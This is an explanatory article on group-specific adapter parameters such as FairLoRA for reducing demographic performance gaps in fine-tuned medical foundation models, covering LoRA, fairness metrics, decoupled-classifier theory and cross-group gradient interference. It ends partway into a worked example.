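# Group-specific adapter parameters for fairness in fine-tuned foundation models

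## What are group-specific adapters, and what problem are they meant to solve?

Group-specific adapters are small sets of trainable parameters that engineers add to a large pretrained model, one set for each demographic group. A model adapted to a task often works better for some groups than for others, and the adapters are meant to reduce this gap. Each set learns only from its own group's examples, while all groups share most of the model. Most tests so far have been in medical imaging, with some on accented speech, dialects and cultural values.

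*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows this fault clearly in CheXzero, a model that learned to read chest X-rays from the images and their clinical reports, without hand-made disease labels. On 666 X-rays from a Stanford collection, CheXzero detected several conditions at least as well as board-certified radiologists, but its missed diagnoses, which can leave ill patients untreated, were less evenly spread across patient groups than theirs. In a much larger Boston collection, it declared ill patients healthy more often when they were female, Black or aged 18 to 40, and more often still when they were Black women. Among women, the rate of this error differed by about 20 percentage points between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

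Newer medical models have similar gaps. *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, a 2025 conference abstract by Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues, compared a conventionally trained network with classifiers built on large pretrained models, using 243,331 X-rays from the Boston collection. The comparison used the label "no finding", so a false positive is an ill patient whom the model calls healthy. The false positive rate was higher for Black patients than for White patients by 0.071 with the conventional network, 0.085 with a medical model called RadDino and 0.066 with Google's CXR Foundation. That is roughly 7 to 9 extra missed patients in every 100 who are ill. The gaps shrank by 18 to 24% when a language model, instead of a rule-based program, extracted the training labels from the reports, so some of the disparity probably came from bad labels and had little to do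 with how the groups shared parameters.

General-purpose chatbots can also show demographic bias. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 radiology cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. Diagnostic accuracy varied with both race and sex, but the significant differences disappeared when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

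### Foundation models, frozen weights and LoRA

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. This adaptation, called fine-tuning, is further training on a smaller set of examples from the task, such as retinal photographs with and without glaucoma. In *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues (2026) name the reduced need for labelled data as one of the main attractions for medicine, where labels are expensive.

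Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the network and leaves the user with another full-sized model for each task. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning freezes the original weights, meaning that training never alters them, and trains only a small added part. That added part is the adapter. (Some authors keep the word for extra layers inserted into the network, but many now use it for any small trainable addition.)

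The most widely used kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced for language models. A neural network consists largely of weight matrices that multiply their inputs. LoRA takes one such matrix, W0, freezes it, and adds a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

W = W0 + BA

If W0 has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The user picks the rank r, which is much smaller than d or k. For an input x, the layer outputs W0x + BAx. B starts at zero, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the original until training changes A and B.

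In ViT-B, a common image model with a width of 768, a 768 × 768 matrix holds 589,824 values. At rank 12, B and A together hold 12 × (768 + 768) = 18,432, about 3% as many. BA can then change the layer's behaviour in at most 12 independent directions, but this restriction often does little harm. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two sufficed for some matrices in GPT-3 whose full rank was 12,288.

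Keeping a separate adapter for every group is practical because adapters take little storage. Hu and colleagues estimate that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 take about 354 gigabytes with LoRA, compared with 35 terabytes as full copies. Engineers can add BA into W0 before deployment so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original, but the merged matrix then contains only one adapter. If a batch includes patients from several groups, each with its own adapter, the adapters have to be kept separate and selected for each patient.

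The gaps don't seem to come from LoRA itself. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on tasks including hate-speech detection, face classification and translation. LoRA was less fair in isolated cases, but there was no consistent pattern, and changing the rank made little difference. LoRA had been a plausible cause because a small correction has less room to fit unusual cases, and earlier work had found that pruning (deleting weights to shrink a model) hurts minority groups most. The argument for group-specific parameters therefore has to rest on the effects of sharing parameters between groups, whichever way the model is fine-tuned.

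### How much to share

Training computes the error on each example, then adjusts the parameters to reduce it using the gradient, which measures how the error changes with each parameter. A pooled model trains on all groups together and has no group-specific parameters, so every group's examples update the same parameters. Cross-group interference occurs when an update that helps the largest group makes predictions worse for a smaller one. Gradient isolation is any arrangement that prevents one group's examples from updating another group's parameters.

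Designs differ in how much of the model they separate by group. With a single pooled adapter, all groups share every parameter. A shared adapter can also contain small group-specific parts. In FairLoRA, from *FairFedMed* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), all groups share two large matrices, and each group has its own short list of scaling values applied between them. A developer can also train a complete adapter for each group, which for three groups and the matrix above means 55,296 trained values instead of 18,432. Decoupled models go furthest, with a separate model for each group. Separating more parameters reduces interference between groups, but each separated parameter learns from only one group's examples.

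All of these change the model or its training. Other remedies, which can be used instead of adapters, rebalance the training data beforehand or adjust the model's outputs afterwards.

### Measuring performance and gaps

Most of the medical studies score models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple reading, which *FairPOT* (2025) writes as a probability:

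AUC = P[f(X⁺) > f(X⁻)]

Here f is the model's score, X⁺ is a random positive case and X⁻ is a random negative one. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is a perfect ranking. A group's AUC is calculated using only cases from that group.

AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a clinic needs a yes-or-no answer, so the model calls a case positive when its score reaches some threshold, usually the same for everybody. The true positive rate is the share of ill patients the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of healthy patients it flags. Two groups can have identical AUCs but very different rates. Suppose a model gives scores of 0.7 and 0.8 to two ill patients in group A, and 0.4 and 0.5 to two healthy ones. In group B, every score is 0.2 lower. Both groups have an AUC of 100%, but a shared threshold of 0.55 flags every ill patient in A and misses half of those in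 B.

Something close to this happens with race in chest X-rays. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, built 117 classifiers on nine public image models and compared race groups separately within the Boston and Stanford hospitals. No classifier had a statistically significant race gap in AUC at either hospital. The false positive rate differed significantly between race groups in 107 classifiers at Boston, by a median of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 at Stanford, by a median of 6. The race group with the fewest false alarms often had the most missed findings too, as one would expect if its scores were lower overall. Pretraining on race-balanced data did not remove the gap, and an image model with random weights had one of about the same size.

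This result complicates the case for group-specific adapters, because if one group's scores are merely shifted, a separate threshold for that group might repair the error rates without any new parameters. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test this, however, and they trained their classifiers on frozen features, so fine-tuned models could behave differently. Some of the non-significant AUC gaps could also be real, since the median observed gap at Boston was 6 points and a gap typically had to be about 8 points to reach significance. How well the classifiers ranked patients did differ by age, with significant AUC gaps within hospitals in 64 of the 117 classifiers. Skin disease may be another exception, since *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, cites a pooled AUC of 0.89 for lighter skin and 0.82 for darker skin.

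Differences in AUC between groups also need careful interpretation, because AUC depends on who is in each group. Very sick and very healthy people are easy to tell apart, so the same model tends to have a higher AUC in a more varied group. In *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, two models that predict opioid outcomes had higher AUCs for Black patients than for White patients. When the researchers selected White patients whose mix of characteristics was similar to that of the Black patients, the AUC for White patients rose to about the same level.

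Papers on this topic commonly summarize group performance in two ways. The accuracy gap is the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups on a stated measure, which may be AUC, plain accuracy or an error rate. Worst-group performance is the model's score on the worst-served group.

The equal opportunity difference is the gap in true positive rates between groups, so it doesn't measure errors on healthy patients. With more than two groups, researchers can take the largest difference between any pair, as in *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026). The statistical parity difference, also called the demographic parity difference, is the gap in how often the model predicts "positive", whether or not the prediction is right. It is an odd target for diagnosis because if 30% of one group and 20% of another have a disease, a flawless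 detector has a statistical parity difference of 10 points. Li and colleagues report both measures but warn that they were designed for two groups and are less informative for an attribute such as race with three or more.

Papers use the abbreviation EOD for two different metrics. Li and colleagues use it for equal opportunity difference, while Ding and colleagues use it for equalized odds difference, which also compares false positive rates. *Fair-MoE* (2025) spells it out both ways within a single section.

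Equity-scaled AUC, or ES-AUC, combines overall performance and evenness in one number. *FairEnc* (2026) gives the usual formula, with a sum over the groups g:

ES-AUC = AUC / (1 + Σ |AUC − AUC_g|)

One of Li and colleagues' results for glaucoma detection illustrates the calculation. The model was trained with FedAvg, a method that averages the weights of models trained at separate sites. Its AUC was 74.6% overall, 81.5% for Asian patients, 78.6% for Black patients and 71.9% for White patients. The group figures differ from the overall AUC by 6.9, 4.0 and 2.7 points, which add up to 13.6 points, or 0.136. Dividing 74.6 by 1.136 gives an ES-AUC of about 65.7%. The accuracy gap is 9.6 points, and worst-group performance is 71.9%. White patients are the worst-served group even though they make up 77% of the dataset.

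ES-AUC scores from different papers are often not comparable because they use different formulas. *Fair Distillation* (2024) averages the distances instead of adding them, which would give 71.4% for the same result. *FairMedFM* (2024) divides by one plus the standard deviation of the group AUCs, which gives about 71.7%. The summed version also tends to fall as the number of groups grows, even if a typical group's AUC is no further from the overall AUC.

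### Closing a gap and raising every group

"Fairer" can mean that the groups' scores moved closer together or that every group gets a better model, and a change can achieve one without the other. The table shows three possible changes to a model that starts with an AUC of 90% for group A and 80% for group B. For simplicity, the overall AUC is the average of the two groups' AUCs.

| Outcome | Group A | Group B | Accuracy gap | Worst group | ES-AUC |
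| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 90 | 80 | 10 | 80 | 77.3 |
| A falls to B's level | 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80.0 |
| Both rise, A by more | 95 | 83 | 12 | 83 | 79.5 |
| Both rise, B by more | 91 | 86 | 5 | 86 | 84.3 |

The size of the performance gap between groups A and B doesn't show whether either group is better off. The gap closes if A falls to B's level, though neither group benefits, and it widens if both improve but A improves more. ES-AUC has the same problem. It rises when A loses ten points with no gain for B, and it is higher in that case than when both groups improve.

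Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, illustrate it with an imaginary lung-cancer screening system that misses more future cancers in Black patients than in White patients. The designers can first flag more of the uncertain cases among Black patients, which catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. Once there are too many false alarms, the only way left to shrink the gap is to flag fewer White patients, so that the system misses more of their cancers too, which does nothing for Black patients. Common fairness methods level down because they look for equal rates at the smallest loss of overall accuracy, and changing uncertain cases in both groups, upward in one and downward in the other, loses less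 accuracy than raising the worse-off group all the way. Mittelstadt and colleagues would instead set a minimum acceptable rate for every group.

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found this problem with threshold optimization, which adjusts decision thresholds to equalize error rates. In one setting, the method met its fairness constraint, but overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy each fell by 13.3 points. Using thresholds alone to fix X-ray gaps could lower accuracy in the same way.

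A small gap between groups can also be the result of a poor model. In *FairLLaVA* (2026), a study of models that write X-ray reports, the general model Qwen2.5-7B had the smallest race and age gaps in report quality, but its overall quality score was 16.10, against 34.32 for the paper's own system. In the extreme case, as *OxEnsemble* (2025) points out, a classifier that gives everyone the same answer satisfies equal opportunity perfectly.

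Group-specific parameters do not by themselves push groups towards equal performance, because training fits each group's parameters to that group's examples without requiring the groups' scores to match. If separation works as its proponents hope, one group can improve without making another worse. But a group with thousands of examples may well gain more from its own parameters than a group with a few dozen, so the gap between them could grow even if every group improves.

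## When does sharing parameters harm a group, and when does separating them?

Sharing parameters harms a group when other groups' examples pull the model away from the answers that group needs. Separating them harms any group with too few examples to train its own parameters well. Which is better depends mostly on how much the groups differ and how many examples each one has.

### How a pooled model can fail a minority

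Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, a measure of error, over all examples. A large group therefore has more influence on the parameters than a small one. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, analysed what happens when the imbalance is severe. They split the loss into two parts:

L = L1 + L0

L1 adds up the errors on the majority's examples and L0 those on the minority's, with both sums divided by the total number of examples, so L0 is small when the minority is small. Bachoc and colleagues proved that every solution of the full problem then lies within 4τ/δ of a solution for the majority alone. Here τ is an upper bound on the gradient and curvature of L0, and δ is the smallest curvature of L1 near its solutions. The proof assumes smooth losses, a small τ and no flat directions at the solutions.

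The two solutions may be close together, but moving from one to the other can be slow because the gradients between them are tiny. In one test, researchers trained an image network on the majority's photographs alone, then continued on the full set, of which the minority made up about 3%. The weights moved by only 0.6% of their length, but this took 469 epochs, or passes through the data. A shorter run could have missed much of what distinguished the minority. The groups weren't demographic and the network started from random weights, so these figures may not carry over to fine-tuning.

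If domination is the only problem, group-specific parameters aren't needed, since a developer can train for longer or give minority examples more weight.

Groups can also pull the parameters in opposing directions. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) gives the usual definition, under which two gradients conflict if the cosine of the angle between them is negative. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and −1 means opposite directions. Suppose groups A and B make up shares p_A and p_B of the data and have average gradients g_A and g_B. A small training step of size η changes B's loss by about

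−η (p_A g_A·g_B + p_B |g_B|²)

Training on B's examples always pushes B's loss down, while training on A's examples pushes it up if the cosine between the two groups' gradients is negative. When the gradients are equally long, B's loss rises overall only if the cosine is below −p_B/p_A. That can't happen if the groups are the same size, but with a 90:10 split between A and B, it happens at any cosine below about −0.11. The same amount of conflict can therefore harm a small group without harming a large one.

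*Gradient Surgery* removes from each task's gradient the part that opposes the other task's gradient. *Recon* (2023) instead finds the shared layers with the most conflict and gives each task its own copy of them, which is close to the idea behind group-specific adapters. Both methods were designed for multi-task models, so their "groups" are tasks.

Conflict at one point in training doesn't prove that the groups need different parameters, because a later set of shared parameters may suit both. But no shared rule can suit both if the same input has a different correct answer in each group. *Fairness without Harm* (Ustun, Liu and Parkes, 2019) gives an example with 604 people in group A and 600 in group B, where the best prediction for each input in A is the worst one in B. Separate classifiers are wrong about 33% of the time in each group. A pooled classifier that ignores group membership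 learns A's rule because A has four more people, so it is wrong about 67% of the time in B. Forcing equal accuracy gives both groups an error rate of 50%, which is worse for each than having its own classifier. CuMA, an adapter method for cultural values, is based on a similar argument that pooled models average conflicting values.

### Different inputs and different answers

Groups can differ in their inputs or in how inputs relate to labels. Photographs of a skin disease look different on light and dark skin, but one sufficiently flexible model could learn to recognize both. Haemoglobin levels, however, relate to anaemia differently in men and women. By the World Health Organization's usual thresholds, 12.5 grams per decilitre indicates anaemia in a man but not in a woman who isn't pregnant, so a model given only that number can't classify both correctly.

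*To Split or Not to Split* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) turns this distinction into a theory. It describes each group s by the distribution of its inputs, P_s, and by its labelling function, y_s(x), the probability that a member of the group with input x has a positive label. The "benefit of splitting" is the loss of the worst-served group under the best single classifier, which doesn't see group membership, minus the loss of the worst-served group when each group has its own best classifier. Loss here is the average distance between the prediction and the true probability. The main results assume unlimited data and allow any classifier, however complicated.

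Under these assumptions, splitting has no benefit if the groups have the same labelling function, even if their inputs are very different, because that function is itself a perfect shared classifier. Splitting also has no benefit if the groups' inputs never overlap, even if their labelling functions differ. A single classifier can then follow one group's rule where that group's inputs lie and the other's rule elsewhere. The benefit is largest when the inputs are alike and the labelling functions differ. If the input distributions are identical, it equals half the average disagreement:

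benefit = ½ E|y_1(X) − y_0(X)|

For example, if the true probabilities differ between two groups by 0.4 on average, the best shared classifier is off by 0.2 for the worst-served group, while separate classifiers can be exactly right.

A developer who looks only at overall performance could easily miss this benefit and conclude that group-specific parameters are pointless. Wang and colleagues show that average loss improves by at most the minority's share of the population times the disagreement measured on its members. If the minority is 10% of the population, the same disagreement of 0.4 improves the average by no more than 0.04.

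With enough capacity and data, groups need their own parameters only if the relation between inputs and labels differs between them, and even then a few may be enough. If a network takes group membership as an input coded 0 or 1, the weight on that input is a group-specific parameter, because only examples coded 1 update it. A large enough network can use that input to apply a different rule to each group.

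Because real models have limited capacity, sharing parameters can harm a group even when the groups' inputs hardly overlap. In an example from Wang and colleagues, each input is a single number. One group's inputs cluster around −10, and those above −10 are positive. The other group's inputs cluster around 10, and those below 10 are positive. A classifier that labels everything between −10 and 10 as positive is almost perfect for both groups, but a classifier with only one cut-off is wrong at least half the time for one of them. By this reasoning, a low-rank adapter might be too restricted to serve every group, although Ding and colleagues found that changing LoRA's rank made little difference to fairness.

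#### Can a pooled model tell the groups apart?

A pooled model can sometimes infer the group from the image. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) explains why this matters by splitting the prediction into one part per group a:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, a) P(a | x)

If the image x reveals the group, P(a | x) is close to 1 for the right group and the pooled prediction is close to that group's own; otherwise, the pooled model averages the groups' answers. The *Primer* reports that classifiers trained to identify the group had AUCs from 0.642 to 0.986, depending on the dataset and attribute. Age was consistently easy to predict, while sex was especially hard to predict from retinal photographs. Group-specific parameters should therefore help more where the image reveals little about the group, provided that the groups' answers differ.

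The correct prediction can differ between groups even when the disease looks the same in both. For example, if a faint shadow on an X-ray is equally common in ill and healthy people, seeing it doesn't change the probability of disease, which might be 30% in one group and 10% in another. Correcting for this difference may take only one extra parameter per group, far fewer than a full adapter.

Other differences between groups come from bad labels. If doctors miss a disease more often in one group, the relation between images and recorded labels will differ for that group. Group-specific parameters would learn the doctors' errors, and performance could even appear to improve on a test set with the same faulty labels.

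### The cost of learning from fewer people

The simplest example of the trade-off is estimating an average. Suppose a researcher measures 900 people in group A and 100 in group B. The groups' true means differ by d, and individual measurements vary around their group's mean with standard deviation s. The researcher can estimate each group's mean with the pooled average or with that group's own average.

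The pooled average is 90% of A's mean plus 10% of B's, so for group B it is off by 0.9d before any noise. The noise adds s²/1000 to the expected squared error, because 1,000 people contribute to the average. For group B, the two options therefore cost

pooled: (0.9d)² + s²/1000

separate: s²/100

Separation wins when 0.81d² is greater than 0.009s², which means that d is greater than about 0.105s.

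For group A, the pooled average is off by only 0.1d, so pooling costs (0.1d)² + s²/1000 and separation costs s²/900. Separation again wins when d exceeds about 0.105s. The threshold is the same because both comparisons reduce to

d² > s² (1/900 + 1/100)

The right-hand side is the variance of the difference between the two sample means, so separating the parameters is worthwhile when the true difference is larger than the typical error in estimating it. The threshold rises to 0.33s with a tenth as many people in each group and falls to 0.033s with ten times as many.

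The two groups have the same threshold but very different stakes, as the expected squared errors below show. They are in units of s²/1000.

| True difference d | B, pooled | B, separate | A, pooled | A, separate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 0.05s | 3.0 | 10.0 | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| 0.2s | 33.4 | 10.0 | 1.40 | 1.11 |

Either mistake raises the error of the small group, B, more than that of A. If the groups are identical, separating them makes B's error ten times as large and A's 11% larger. If they differ by 0.2s, pooling them more than triples B's error and increases A's by about a quarter.

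Partial sharing can do better than either pooling or separation. At the threshold, pooling and separation each give B an error of 10 units. Giving each person in A one eleventh the weight of a person in B when estimating B's average lowers the error to 5.5. This supports using adapters that combine shared and group-specific parts. The best weight depends on d, though, and with only 100 people in B the researcher can't estimate d very precisely.

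An adapter has thousands of values to learn, so noise is a greater danger than it is for a mean. Starting from a pretrained model and stopping training early both help limit that danger, but the 0.105s figure still shouldn't be taken as a rule for adapters.

### The theory of decoupled classifiers

The theory of group-specific parameters began with whole classifiers, well before anyone applied it to adapters. In *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning*, Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2018) asked how much accuracy a model can lose by sharing parameters across groups, even when each person's group is an input. In their example, a feature x1 predicts the label perfectly, but a positive value means "yes" in one group and "no" in the other. A linear classifier can't be more than 50% accurate on both groups at once. Adding group membership as an input doesn't help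 because it only shifts the cut-off and leaves the weight on x1 the same for everyone.

"Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning" defines the "cost of coupling" as the loss of the best shared classifier minus the loss of the best separate classifiers for each group, on the data distribution that makes this difference largest. For two groups and yes-or-no features, the paper proves that the cost is at least 1/4 for linear regression with squared error, linear classifiers, and decision trees of limited size. On such a distribution, whichever shared classifier the developer picks, at least one group could reduce its loss by 1/4 or more by using another classifier of the same type. This is a worst case, and the theorem does not show how common such data are. A decision tree of unlimited size has no cost of coupling, because it can branch on group membership first.

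Dwork and colleagues train several candidate classifiers for each group and then pick the combination with the lowest "joint loss", which can include a penalty for unequal treatment. One such joint loss for two groups with error rates e1 and e2 is

(1 − λ)(e1 + e2) + λ|e1 − e2|

where λ is the weight on equality. At λ = 1/2, minimizing it amounts to minimizing the worst group's error. Above 1/2, it can reward levelling down. With λ = 0.75 and error rates of 10% and 20%, the joint loss is 0.15. Raising the first group's error to 20% lowers the joint loss to 0.10, although nobody has gained. The method's optimality guarantee excludes losses of this kind.

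For small groups, Dwork and colleagues add the other groups' examples at a reduced weight, as in the partial sharing above. Their error bound assumes that if one classifier beats another by some margin in one group, it does so by a similar margin in the others. They tested the method with linear regression on more than 40 public datasets, using an arbitrary yes-or-no feature in place of a demographic attribute. Decoupling with borrowed examples improved performance much more often than it hurt. Without borrowed examples, decoupled models did significantly worse on a number of datasets than a shared model that took the group as an input.

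#### Guarantees that no group loses

Ustun and colleagues approached decoupling from medical ethics and asked when each group would choose its own classifier. They set two conditions, where R_z(h) is the true error rate of classifier h on group z, h_z is the group's own classifier and h_0 is the pooled one:

Rationality: R_z(h_z) ≤ R_z(h_0)

Envy-freeness: R_z(h_z) ≤ R_z(h_z′) for every other group z′

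The two conditions are that each group does at least as well with its own classifier as with the pooled one, and at least as well as with any other group's. Both hold on the training data if all the classifiers come from the same family and each group's classifier makes the fewest possible mistakes on that group. Standard training doesn't guarantee this because it minimizes a smoother substitute for the number of mistakes.

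Both conditions are harder to guarantee for new patients. Ustun and colleagues proved that they hold with high probability if every group has at least 64 ln|H| / ε² examples, where |H| is the number of classifiers the method can choose from and ε is the group's smallest advantage on the training data. With only 1,000 possible classifiers and an advantage of 5 percentage points, each group needs about 177,000 people. This sample size is sufficient but far from necessary, so much smaller groups can still benefit, but most medical datasets are too small for the guarantee to apply.

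Ustun and colleagues use a tree that splits the population by one attribute at a time. They test candidate trees on held-out data and discard any that perform significantly worse for some group than another available classifier. The final version had no significant violations of this condition on any of five datasets. This result is weaker evidence for small groups, because the procedure counts a group as unharmed unless a test detects harm, and a test on a few dozen people can miss a large loss in performance.

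The guarantees also allow accuracy gaps to grow. On a sleep apnoea dataset with six groups, training a separate logistic regression for each group widened the largest accuracy gap by 12.5 percentage points, with no significant violation of the guarantees. The tree used two classifiers for the six groups and narrowed the gap by 6.8 points.

In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) applied similar checks to six clinical datasets and found clear losses for some groups. On a sleep apnoea dataset of 1,152 people, training a separate logistic regression for each of six age and sex groups reduced the overall error rate by 7.0 points. Error fell by 21.7 points for the group that gained most, but rose by 7.8 for another. On a dataset of 1,341 intensive-care patients, error fell by 13.0 points for one group and rose by 8.6 for another, while overall error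 rose slightly. No way of using group membership avoided harm on every dataset. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest giving each group whichever available model, including the pooled one, works best for it.

Wang and colleagues' theory explains these losses. With unlimited data, splitting can never harm a group, because each group could keep the shared classifier. With limited data, their bounds include an error term that grows roughly as √(D/n), where n is the size of the smallest group and D measures how flexible the classifier is. Flexible models are therefore riskier to split. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about medical images, and its method uses the pooled model for any group that does better with it.

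### How to measure interference

Cross-group interference is possible in theory, but whether it occurs in a particular model is an empirical question. Checking whether the cosine between the groups' average gradients is negative is an unreliable test, because gradients are noisy and even two samples from the same group can produce conflicting ones.

Bui, Yao and Wang (2026), in *GRAIN*, measured how often gradients conflict between two random halves of a batch. They fine-tuned a language model twice with different random seeds and counted the steps at which the gradients were small and the two halves' gradients had a negative cosine similarity. These made up 12.4% of steps in a successful run and 43.2% in a failed one. The halves did not differ systematically, so a similar figure for men and women would not be evidence that sharing parameters between them causes harm.

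A better test compares agreement between groups with agreement within a group. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Endpoint and Semantic Transition Learning for Zero-Shot Composed Image Retrieval*, used this approach for two training objectives that shared a LoRA adapter. For each layer, they calculated

interference = within-objective cosine − between-objective cosine

The within-objective cosine compares gradients from two separate sets of batches for the same objective. Interference peaked in the middle and deep layers, which suggests that a developer might need to separate only part of an adapter.

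The same calculation would work for demographic groups. A researcher would freeze the model at one point in training, draw two separate samples from each group and compute the average gradient of each sample. If the cosine similarity is 0.10 between groups and 0.12 within them, noise explains nearly all the disagreement. If it is 0.10 between groups and 0.60 within them, the groups' gradients differ by much more than noise would explain. The samples should be the same size, since smaller ones give noisier averages. They should also contain the same proportion of ill patients, because otherwise a difference in how common the disease is could be mistaken for a difference in the parameters the groups need.

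Conflicting gradients may not matter much for performance, even when the conflict is measured well. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) tracked the percentage of task or domain pairs with conflicting gradients throughout training and found that it did not correlate well with model performance. Measuring gradients can suggest where to separate parameters, but showing that sharing them harms a group requires training the model with and without the other group's examples and comparing the results.

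No published study appears to have compared gradients within and between demographic groups in a fine-tuned foundation model. The closest is *Grad2Fair* (2026), which studied networks that classify people from their connections in a graph. Among people the network misclassified, the average gradients of two demographic groups differed more when the training data were more biased. On data from a real social network, Pokec-z, the two groups' gradients overlapped completely. However, *Grad2Fair* measured the size of the difference, and two gradients can differ in size without opposing each other.

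Cross-group interference is still a plausible explanation for the accuracy gaps in medical foundation models, though no direct measurement supports it. *REMIND* (2026) compares each group's main gradient direction with that of the whole dataset, but it groups patients by the kinds of data they are missing. *Balancing Fairness and Performance in Healthcare AI* (2025) measures conflict between a loss for accuracy and a loss for fairness, not between groups.

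## How does FairLoRA keep groups apart, and where does interference remain?

FairLoRA separates groups only partly. It trains each group's scaling values on that group's examples alone, but trains the two much larger shared matrices on examples from every group, so groups can still interfere with each other.

### The update

Li and colleagues built FairLoRA on CLIP, a foundation model that matches images with text. They froze CLIP and put the adapters in the part that processes images. To detect glaucoma, the model compares its representation of an eye scan with its representation of a text prompt such as "Glaucoma".

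Where ordinary LoRA adds BA to the frozen matrix W0, FairLoRA adds a product of three matrices:

W = W0 + U S_g V

All groups share U and V, while each group g has its own S_g. For a layer with n inputs and m outputs, U is m × r, S_g is r × r and V is r × n, where r is the rank.

A short code selects the right S_g. With three race groups, the code has three entries, π_Asian, π_Black and π_White, of which one is 1 and the others are 0 (a "one-hot" code). The model computes

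S = π_Asian S_Asian + π_Black S_Black + π_White S_White

so for a Black patient, only S_Black remains. The model uses the code both in training and in diagnosis, which means that it normally needs to know each patient's group.

Li and colleagues use rank 12 for ViT-B. At that rank, U and V together hold 18,432 values for a 768 × 768 matrix. Three groups add 3 × 12 = 36 values if S_g is diagonal, or 3 × 144 = 432 if it is full. The paper describes S_g as an r × r matrix of singular values and initializes it with one value per rank, which suggests that it is diagonal. Group-specific parameters would then make up about 0.2% of the adapter, compared with 2.3% if S_g were full.

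A diagonal S_g turns the correction into a sum of r parts:

U S_g V = s_g1 u_1 v_1 + … + s_gr u_r v_r

Each row v_i of V detects one pattern in the layer's input, and the matching column u_i of U is the change in output it triggers. The value s_gi sets the strength of that change for group g. A larger value strengthens the change, zero turns it off and a negative value reverses it. This would be enough for the example from Dwork and colleagues in which a feature means "yes" in one group and "no" in the other, because the groups could share the pattern and have scaling values with opposite signs. But no group can use a pattern that is missing from V. A full S_g would let a group connect a pattern to a different output change, but the group would still be limited to the patterns in V and the changes in U.

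### Starting values and training across hospitals

U starts at zero and V starts with random values, so the adapted model initially behaves like plain CLIP for every group. The scaling values start between 0.1 and 0.5. All groups share the same values in the first half of the ranks, while in the second half the values shift cyclically from one group to the next, so the groups have their largest values at different ranks. For example, with three ranks in the second half, three groups could start with (0.3, 0.2, 0.1), (0.1, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1, 0.3). The identical half is meant to provide stable features for everyone, and the shifted half to leave room for differences. Li and colleagues found that this mixture trained more steadily than giving all groups identical values.

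Training is federated, so hospitals keep their patients' data and send only adapter values to a central server. In each round of the eye-scan experiments, the server picks two of three sites at random. Each site trains its copy of U, V and the S_g matrices on its own patients and sends them back. The server averages the copies of U, the copies of V and, separately for each group, the copies of S_g. It therefore never averages S_Asian with S_White in this step, but U and V combine updates from every site and group.

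### Which parameters an example can change

The chain rule shows which parameters a single patient can affect. For a patient from group g with input x, the layer's output is h = W0x + U S_g V x. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to h. Leaving out LoRA's constant scaling factor, the gradients are

for U: δ (S_g V x)ᵀ

for V: (U S_g)ᵀ δ xᵀ

for S_g: (Uᵀ δ)(V x)ᵀ

for any other group's S: 0

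With a diagonal S_g, only the diagonal entries of the third expression apply. The last gradient is zero because the code multiplies the other groups' matrices by zero. Gradient isolation is therefore exact for the scaling values, at least when the loss for one patient doesn't depend on the other patients in the batch. The gradients for U and V are generally not zero, whichever group the patient belongs to.

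The first step changes only U, which the groups share. Because U starts at zero, the gradients for V and S_g are zero at that step.

For a small step of size η on group A's examples, group B's loss changes by about

−η (∇_U L_A · ∇_U L_B + ∇_V L_A · ∇_V L_B)

where ∇_U L_A is the gradient of A's loss with respect to U, and so on. In a pooled adapter, this sum would cover every parameter. FairLoRA removes only the terms for the scaling values, which are a tiny fraction of the total. Parameter counts don't measure influence, however, since a scaling value affects a whole column of U and a whole row of V.

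The scaling values also control how much groups interfere through U and V. Group A's gradient for u_i is proportional to s_Ai, and a change in u_i affects group B's output in proportion to s_Bi. Interference through u_i is therefore proportional to s_Ai × s_Bi, and the same is true of v_i. The product is 0.25 if both values are 0.5, but 0.05 if one is 0.5 and the other is 0.1. The shifted starting values should reduce interference somewhat from the start.

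If no two groups had a nonzero value at the same rank, they would not interfere with each other through U or V. With three groups and 12 ranks, each group would then effectively have its own rank-4 adapter and would gain nothing from the others' examples. FairLoRA's starting values are all above zero, and nothing in its design forces training to separate the groups this way.

### A worked example of the leak

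A model with one shared number u and one scaling value s_g per group g shows the problem. The effective weight for group g is u × s_g. Suppose u = 1 and s_A = s_B = 0.5, so both effective weights are 0.5, but A needs 1.0 and B needs 0.2. The loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1.

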